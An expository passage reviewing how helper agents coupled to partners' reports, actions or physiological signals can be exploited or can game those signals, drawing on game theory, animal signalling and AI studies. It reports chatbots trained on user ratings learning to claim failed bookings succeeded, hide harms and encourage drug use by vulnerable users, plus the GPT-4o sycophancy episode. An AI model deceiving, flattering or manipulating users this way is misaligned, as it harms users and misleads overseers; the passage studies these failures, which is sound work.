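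Agents from different firms can observe one another's actions within sensor range. The firms have little reason to share rewards, and a reward is hard to interpret without the function that produced it. Battery level would be easier to share, because it is a physical quantity with common units. The receiving firm would have to trust either figure, so the sender could misreport it. Freezing is also less safe here, because another firm can update its vehicles at any time, and the updated vehicles may behave unlike any partner in the simulator.

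Animals don't report anything on purpose. An observer can watch what they do and measure some of their internal states with a thermometer or a blood test, but can only estimate how rewarding an outcome was, for example from how hard an animal will work to get it again.

An observer can see some of a person's actions, measure some bodily states and ask questions, but no instrument can measure a person's reward. Brain activity may correlate with it, but a person has no single number that a helper could add to its own reward. Designers therefore use substitutes, each of which represents something different.

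- A rating is a judgement that someone makes afterwards about whatever the question asked. It depends on memory and on how that person uses the scale, and people who don't answer leave no rating.
- A purchase is an action. It suggests that the buyer expected the item to be worth its price, given their money and the alternatives. A hungry person with no money buys nothing, so a helper coupled to sales would have no reason to feed them.
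- A physiological measurement describes the body. Heart rate rises with both joy and fear, so it shows how stirred up someone is but not whether they like it. Blood sugar is closer to a need.

Suppose a care robot brings lunch to a man with diabetes who loves the dessert. He rates the meal highly and orders it again, while his blood sugar rises further above the healthy range. A robot coupled to his ratings or orders would bring more dessert, while one coupled to his blood sugar would stop. A designer who wants to couple a robot to a person's reward therefore has to choose whether to measure that reward by what the person says, what he does or the state he is in.

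### Limits on emotion recognition in the EU

EU law restricts one way of reading internal states. Article 5(1)(f) of the AI Act, which Mishcon de Reya's *Article 5* reproduces, prohibits the marketing or use of AI systems to infer people's emotions in workplaces and educational institutions, except for medical or safety reasons. The ban has applied since 2 February 2025, according to *Prohibited practices*, a page by the German regulator Bundesnetzagentur. The European Commission published non-binding guidelines on the ban two days later.

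The law firm Lewis Silkin (2025) explains that only inferences from biometric data count as emotion recognition under the Act. HRD's *EU's new AI Act restricts emotion recognition systems in workplaces* gives facial expressions and voice patterns as examples, and reports that the restriction also covers recruitment and probation periods. The Act's definition includes intentions as well as emotions, but Future of Privacy Forum's *Red Lines under EU AI Act* notes that the ban mentions only emotions. A warehouse robot that predicts where a worker is about to walk would therefore seem to fall outside the ban.

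A robot that read workers' faces to decide whom to help would probably break the rule. The recital in artificialintelligenceact.eu's *AI Act Documents* limits the exception to systems sold "strictly for medical or safety reasons", such as therapeutic use, so general helpfulness doesn't qualify. The designer could instead couple the robot to the emotions of simulated workers during training, then freeze a policy that doesn't infer anyone's emotions on the job. That robot would have a reason to help but would often help at the wrong time.

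The same ban would not apply to a robot caring for someone in a private home, because the home is neither a workplace nor a school for that person, though it may be a workplace for a visiting nurse. The ban's wording also does not obviously cover bodily needs such as hunger, since these are not clearly emotions. A robot at work might therefore be allowed to respond to a worker's low blood sugar but not to the irritation on his face.

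## How each signal can be manipulated

A signal that the law lets a helper read can still be false. Suppose a hospital robot earns more reward when its patients show less pain. A patient who wants company can exploit the robot by groaning until it comes over. The robot could also raise its own reward by giving a patient a sedative that relaxes the face but leaves the injury untreated.

### Misreported rewards

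A simulator gives the helper its partner's true reward, but a partner that reports its own reward can report any number. If the helper adds w times that number to its own reward, a partner that multiplies its reports by ten makes its reward count ten times as much. The rescaling that Demir and colleagues use would cancel a constant multiplier, but it would not stop a partner from reporting a low reward to get help.

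Two agents that each gain from the other's reports can both inflate their own. *A Robust Efficient Dynamic Mechanism* (2021) gives an example from economics. In every round, each agent privately learns whether a joint project would be worth 1,000 or −1 to it, with even odds. The project goes ahead if the reports favour it, and each agent then receives its own payoff plus a payment equal to the other's report. A helper with a weight of 1 maximises the same sum. An agent whose true value is −1 loses at most 2 by reporting 1,000, and its partner gains at least 999. Without any agreement, each can keep reporting 1,000 for as long as the other does. The project then goes ahead even in the quarter of rounds when it harms both. Two artificial helpers trained on each other's reports could likewise record huge rewards while both became slightly worse off.

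Some designs let agents add to one another's rewards directly. *Deception in Social Learning* (Chelărescu, 2021) reviews these designs and describes how an agent could misuse them in Harvest. With an unlimited supply of gifts, it could reward the others for exploring less and then keep most of the apples. The others would be maximising their total reward correctly, so they couldn't detect the manipulation from that total. The example is hypothetical, and Chelărescu ran no experiments. He cites a study by Lupu and Precup in which gifts worked best when they came out of the giver's own reward. Under that rule, an agent would also have to give up much of its own reward to bribe others.

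He also cites Lin and colleagues, who cut a trained team's win rate in the video game StarCraft II from 98.9% to 0% by altering what a single member observed.

### Exploitation without a lie

A partner doesn't need to falsify anything if the helper cooperates with everyone, as the guilty agents of Hughes and colleagues did. *Scalable Evaluation of Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning with Melting Pot* (2021) tested how prosocial agents cope with strangers. Leibo, Duéñez-Guzmán and colleagues trained groups of agents with three learning algorithms, once on individual rewards and once on rewards shared across the group. They then stopped the learning and replaced some members with unfamiliar bots.

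One game was a 16-player version of Harvest in which the bots stripped patches bare and often fired their beams. The table shows the average return of the trained agents, excluding the bots.

| Algorithm and reward | No bots | 2 bots | 6 bots |
|---|---|---|---|
| A3C, individual | 16.1 | 16.1 | 16.7 |
| A3C, shared | 51.2 | 16.4 | 5.5 |
| OPRE, individual | 16.2 | 16.1 | 16.7 |
| OPRE, shared | 64.0 | 23.7 | 10.4 |
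| V-MPO, individual | 16.3 | 16.2 | 15.9 |
| V-MPO, shared | 65.7 | 24.5 | 13.4 |

Among themselves, the prosocial agents collected three to four times as much as the selfish ones. Two bots cut their return by almost two thirds, and with six bots the prosocial agents did worse than the selfish agents. The bots did not reduce the selfish agents' return, because those agents were already stripping the patches.

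Leibo and colleagues say that the prosocial agents had learned only to cooperate because they never met a defector in training. The lack of defectors may therefore have mattered more than the coupling, and training the agents with some defectors might have helped. Each figure also comes from a single training run.

An agent can score low in these tests without being exploited. In a Prisoner's Dilemma with seven bots that nearly always cooperated, a prosocial agent scored about 6 and a selfish one between 21 and 31. The prosocial agent scored less because it did not take advantage of the bots. On average across the games, the bots earned more when they played with prosocial agents. In Cleanup, groups trained on individual rewards earned nothing among themselves, and only the prosocial algorithms learned to do significantly better than random. Leibo and colleagues conclude that an agent has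 to adjust its balance of selfishness and prosociality to the other players.

### Actions staged for an observer

Actions are harder to fake than reports because they have real effects. But people who know that a robot is learning from them may act differently while it watches. *Multi-Principal Assistance Games* (Fickinger, Critch and colleagues, 2020) studies a robot that observes several people, infers what they want and then tries to maximise the sum of their payoffs.

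Suppose Anna and Ben, the flatmates with the heaters, share a robot that will work ten hours a day in the garden or the kitchen. It watches each of them for a day and copies the average. Anna wants it to spend six hours in the garden, and Ben wants two. If both behave naturally, the robot will spend four hours there. But Anna can get her six by gardening for all ten hours, since her best demonstration is

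number of people × her target − what the others demonstrate = 2 × 6 − 2 = 10.

If Ben expects this, he will avoid the garden altogether. The average will then be five hours, and the robot will have learned only which of them likes gardening more.

A common family of algorithms for learning from demonstrations matches averages in this way. Fickinger and colleagues show that a person, or their software, can quickly compute the best demonstration to stage. They also apply a 1978 theorem by the philosopher Allan Gibbard to show that no rule can fully solve the problem. If people might want anything, a rule that never rewards strategic behaviour must let one person choose, allow only two outcomes, or pick at random among rules of these kinds.

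In an earlier paper with the same main title, Fickinger, Zhuang and colleagues (2020) used a small grid world to compute a person's best demonstration to a helper shared with someone else. Honest behaviour was best when the other person liked something the first person also liked, but staged behaviour was better when the other person cared only about something the first person was indifferent to. People therefore have most reason to mislead a shared helper when their wishes differ, which is also when the helper most needs to know those wishes.

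A real example is Tay, a chatbot that Microsoft released in 2016 to learn conversation from Twitter users. In less than a day, pranksters trained it to make racist comments, partly by sending extreme messages and partly by sending a large number of messages.

### The cost of asking for help

Displayed distress is the easiest of the three signals to fake, because groaning takes almost no effort. Biologists have used the Sir Philip Sidney game, which John Maynard Smith introduced in 1991, to study when such signals stay honest. *The evolution of lying in well-mixed populations* (2019) describes it as a game between two relatives. One is either healthy or needy and can signal for help, which lowers its own payoff by c. The other decides whether to help. Each values the other's gains and losses at a fraction r of its own.

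In a simple version with additive losses, the water is worth a = 0.8 to a needy player and b = 0.2 to a healthy one. The donor loses d = 0.1 by giving it away, and r = 0.25.

- The donor gains ra − d = 0.1 by helping a needy relative and loses 0.05 by helping a healthy one, so it wants to help only the needy.
- A needy player gains a − rd = 0.775 from receiving the water, after counting a quarter of the donor's loss.
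- A healthy player gains b − rd = 0.175.

Signals are honest only if they cost more than the water is worth to a healthy player and less than it is worth to a needy one:

0.175 < c < 0.775

If players lose nothing by asking for help, healthy players will ask too, so the donor learns nothing from a request and has to treat everyone the same way. With these numbers, the donor helps everyone if more than a third of players are needy, and no one otherwise.

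Honest signalling can leave players worse off than no signalling. Suppose sending a signal lowers the sender's payoff by 0.2 and half of all players are needy. With honest signals, the two players together gain an average of 0.25 per meeting, compared with 0.4 if nobody signals and the donor helps everyone. If only a fifth are needy, honest signals produce an average gain of 0.1, and without them the donor would help nobody. These signals are therefore most useful when need is rare.

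*Biological Signals as Handicaps* (Grafen, 1990) formally models the idea that costs keep signals honest, and proves that, under fairly general conditions, any stable signalling in the model meets the idea's requirements. But costs are necessary only when there is a conflict of interest. In a Web of Stories interview, Maynard Smith recalled finding "a whole range of circumstances" in which cost-free signals are reliable, because the signaller wants help only when the donor would want to give it. If the water in the example were worth 0.02 to a healthy player, receiving it would be a net loss of 0.005 after counting the donor's sacrifice, so no healthy player would fake need.

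### Cuckoo chicks

Begging for food uses a nestling's energy, attracts predators and takes food from siblings that share its genes. A cuckoo chick grows up in another species' nest and is unrelated to every other bird in it (r = 0 in the game), so it has little reason to limit its begging.

*Supernormal Stimulus Begging Calls of Brood‐Parasitic Nestlings Depress the Parental Care* cites a study by Davies and colleagues in which a single common cuckoo chick's begging calls stimulated reed warblers as much as a whole brood of their own chicks did. *Three sympatric host nestlings eavesdrop on cuckoo nestling distress calls* reports that a week-old cuckoo chick's calls can match the combined volume of a host brood. The chick does need food, so its calls mislead the warblers only about the number of chicks calling. A helper that checked whether its partner was hungry would not detect this deception.

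Some cuckoos also adapt their calls to the listener. Young Horsfield's bronze-cuckoos normally sound like the chicks of their usual host, the superb fairy-wren. *Re-evaluating vocal production learning in non-oscine birds* reports that when researchers moved newly hatched cuckoos to thornbill nests, the cuckoos' calls became highly similar to those of young thornbills over the nestling period. *Host‐Specific Vocal Similarity in Fledgling Levaillant's Cuckoos and Babblers in West Africa* reports that Levaillant's cuckoos raised by their main host sounded like it, but those raised by a secondary host did not, perhaps because that host feeds chicks regardless of how they sound.

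Partners could not fake need with the helpers that Yoshida and Man trained, because a partner's body determined its expression. If a partner with energy of −0.1 could display the expression of one at −0.9, the helper would value feeding it at 8.5 instead of 0.5. A helper whose own energy was −0.4 would then give away a meal worth 7 to itself.

A partner faking hunger would have to look better after each meal and then worse again to keep being fed. This helper earns its reward from a fall in the drive it reads, so it would get no reward for feeding a partner that always looked starved. A similar constraint applies with a helper coupled to the level of displayed distress, because it too learns from whatever changes when it helps.

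### A helper that improves the signal

Now suppose the partner is honest. Its energy is −0.5, and the helper estimates its drive from its expression, as in the self-decoder experiments. The table uses the same settings, β = 100 and a weight of 0.5, and adds three actions absent from Yoshida and Man's worlds.

| What the helper does | Drive it reads, before and after | Helper's reward | Partner's energy |
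|---|---|---|---|
| Feeds the partner once | 0.25, 0.16 | 4.5 | Rises to −0.4 |
| Masks the partner's expression so that it reads as 0 | 0.25, 0 | 12.5 | Unchanged |
| Shifts the partner's set point to −0.5 | 0.25, 0 | 12.5 | Unchanged |
| Leaves, if only partners in view count | 0.25, none | 12.5 | Unchanged |

Masking the expression immediately earns the helper as much reward as providing five meals would. A helper that could do either would learn to mask, unless masking was slow or difficult. Sanyal's lesion experiments showed the same dependence on the signal.

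Shifting the partner's set point works only if the helper updates its estimate of that set point. With people, this could mean talking someone into expecting less or giving them a drug that suppresses appetite. A designer can remove the incentive to shift the set point by fixing the helper's estimate at a healthy level, but the helper will then also ignore real changes, such as a patient's need for more food during a fever. A helper coupled to the person's own reward is more exposed to set-point shifts because its only information is what the person finds rewarding.

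Designers can easily make the mistake of rewarding a helper for avoiding needy partners. Several designs sum the drives only of agents in view, so the helper can remove a starving partner's drive from the sum by walking away, and it is penalized for meeting one. Byrnes described the same temptation in people who look away from suffering. A designer can instead keep a partner's last known drive in the sum until the helper sees the partner again, and leave it there if the partner dies.

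Homeostatic rewards protect against one kind of manipulation: causing a need in order to relieve it. If the helper let its partner fall from −0.4 to −0.5, it would lose 4.5 and earn the same 4.5 later by feeding the partner. Because later rewards count for less, the helper would have a net loss. A robot that earned a point for each rescue, with no penalty for the accident, would gain each time it caused an accident and then performed the rescue.

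### Chatbots trained on user ratings

Training a chatbot on thumbs-up ratings couples it to what its user displays, and the user's condition matters only as far as it affects the rating. Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) trained language models this way in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*. They started with models that already behaved safely, had other language models play the users and give ratings, and repeatedly retrained on the conversations with especially good or bad ratings.

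One scenario closely resembles masking an expression. A user asked the chatbot to book something, such as a flight, but the booking tool returned an error that the user could not see. Admitting the error usually got a bad rating, so the chatbot learned to say that the booking had succeeded, or to ask whether the user really wanted to travel given the weather.

Another scenario is closer to shifting a set point. Simulated users asked whether to try something harmful for the first time, such as smoking. Those who tried it enjoyed it and gave better ratings later in the conversation, so the model learned to leave out the drawbacks. Williams and colleagues concede that this set-up is unrealistic.

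Another experiment tested whether a few vulnerable users are enough for a chatbot to learn harmful behaviour. In conversations resembling therapy, some users approved when the chatbot encouraged actions such as taking drugs, and others did not. Even when only 2% of users approved, the model learned to recognise them from their background descriptions, encouraged them, and gave everyone else appropriate advice. Standard tests for flattery and toxic language found no difference between this model and the original.

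The attempted remedies had mixed results. Adding ordinary safety examples, up to 75% of the training data, did little to reduce the harmful behaviour in the therapy conversations but improved the model's test scores. Using a second model to remove harmful conversations from the training data often helped. In the booking scenario, however, the chatbot stopped lying about the booking but talked more users out of booking instead, which is harder to detect.

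The experiments involved no real users, so they show what training on ratings like these can produce, not how many people give such ratings. Even if few people do, the 2% result is a concern, because a small vulnerable minority of a service's millions of users could be enough to produce the same behavior.

### The GPT-4o update

OpenAI had a similar problem with real users in April 2025, when an update to ChatGPT's GPT-4o model made it flatter people, validate their doubts and encourage impulsive actions. The company began withdrawing the update three days after releasing it. *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (OpenAI, 2025) explains that the company trains models on several reward signals with different weights, and that the update added one based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, which can favour agreeable answers. OpenAI believes that this and other changes together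 weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting flattery.

The checks before release had a related weakness, because they relied partly on the kind of signal that had helped to distort the model. OpenAI gave the update to a small number of users, who seemed to like it. Its other tests also looked good, but none tracked flattery specifically. Some expert testers felt the model's behaviour was slightly off, but OpenAI went with the users' response.

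The case shows that the problem can occur outside a simulation. It doesn't show how much the ratings contributed, because OpenAI changed several things at once and called its explanation an early assessment. In its first statement, *Sycophancy in GPT-4o* (2025), as quoted in a forum post, OpenAI admitted that it had "focused too much on short-term feedback". It has since promised to test for flattery before each release and to block a launch over such behaviour even when user tests look good.

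### Making false signals expensive

One defence against dishonest partners is to make signalling costly. According to *Undermining Mental Proof* (2024), a cost can separate honest from dishonest signallers if it is higher for the dishonest, or if it is the same for everyone but the honest have more to gain. The Sidney game meets the second condition. Distress often meets neither, because signalling is harder for a weak partner than for a strong one. If signalling in the earlier example costs a needy player 0.8 and a healthy one 0.1, only the healthy player asks for water.

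A penalty for signalling can also discourage signals that help others. *Signal Use and Emergent Cooperation* (2025) describes simulated animals that signal honestly because they earn a reward when their listeners benefit. It warns that such a penalty could end useful signalling.

Fickinger and colleagues rely on a natural deterrent. People who live with the results of their demonstrations give up something they want when they stage one, as Anna would by gardening all day. Their β measures how much people care about the direct results of a demonstration compared with what the robot does afterwards. (This β is unrelated to the scaling constant in Yoshida and Man's reward.) In a vote among three people with three options, the share of possible preferences that left room for manipulation fell from a third at β = 0 to a ninth at β = 1. When β is high enough, nobody gains by staging a demonstration.

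But a high β means that the person's own actions matter much more than the robot's, so this defence works best when the robot's help makes little difference. It doesn't work for someone who is too ill to demonstrate anything.

### Checking signals

A helper can also let partners signal for free and check whether they are telling the truth. *How online misinformation works* (2025) points out that the cost that deters lying can come from the consequences of lying rather than from the signal itself. For example, some male sparrows have plumage badges that advertise fighting ability, and other birds punish those that exaggerate it. *The evolution of lying in well-mixed populations* cites research in which punishment helped keep even free signals honest, provided that the conflict of interest was moderate.

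In the Sidney example, suppose the helper checks a share q of free requests, refuses any faker it catches and fines it 0.7. A healthy player then gains by faking only if

(1 − q) × 0.175 > q × 0.7,

so checking slightly more than one request in five is enough. Without the fine, faking would pay unless the helper checked every request. The fine creates its own problem, because a faulty test would punish some partners who really are in need.

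Checks also take time and energy, and some are dangerous. Dawkins and Guilford (1991) argue in *The corruption of honest signalling* that animals will often settle for less reliable signals that are easier to assess when a full assessment would add too little to justify the effort or risk. A care robot could do a blood test before every meal, but its patient might prefer occasionally being served a meal they don't need to being tested each time.

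### Combining signals and limiting the weight

Faking is harder when the helper compares several signals. Suppose the partner at −0.1 looks as if it is at −0.9, but the meals the helper has seen it eat indicate the true value. If the helper averages the two readings, it values feeding the partner at 4.5, which is about half of what the expression alone suggests but still nine times too much. It could ignore the false display by acting on the milder reading, but it would then neglect a partner that was starving and hid it well, or one whose hunger the meal count did not reflect. Adding a signal can also make things worse, as OpenAI found when user ratings weakened the influence of a better signal.

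A lower coupling weight limits what a helper will give up for others. Suppose the helper in the Sidney game has a weight w in place of relatedness, and its partner is selfish. If the helper knew who was needy, it would help needy partners at any w above 0.125 and healthy ones only above 0.5. Now suppose a fifth of partners are needy and signals are free, so they all ask. A helper at w = 0.4 helps everyone who asks, and four fifths of its help goes to the healthy. At w = 0.25 it helps no one, which ends the exploitation but also leaves the needy without help.

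A designer could instead limit how much any one partner receives. This would stop a partner from exploiting the agent, but it would also cut off someone with a chronic illness. The weight given to a partner could also depend on its behaviour, as in the switching agent of Morri and colleagues, but this could punish partners that are too weak to cooperate.

Lowering the weight does not make an agent prefer feeding its partner to masking its expression. Feeding is worth 4.5 and masking 12.5 at w = 0.5, and 0.9 and 2.5 at w = 0.1, so masking is always worth almost three times as much. The designer has to put the signal out of the helper's reach, for example by training the helper on true energy levels in a simulator and then freezing its policy. A frozen helper can't learn to tamper with its partner's expression after deployment, but it also can't learn to recognise a new kind of cheat. The prosocial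 agents of Leibo and colleagues had the same limitation when they met the bots.
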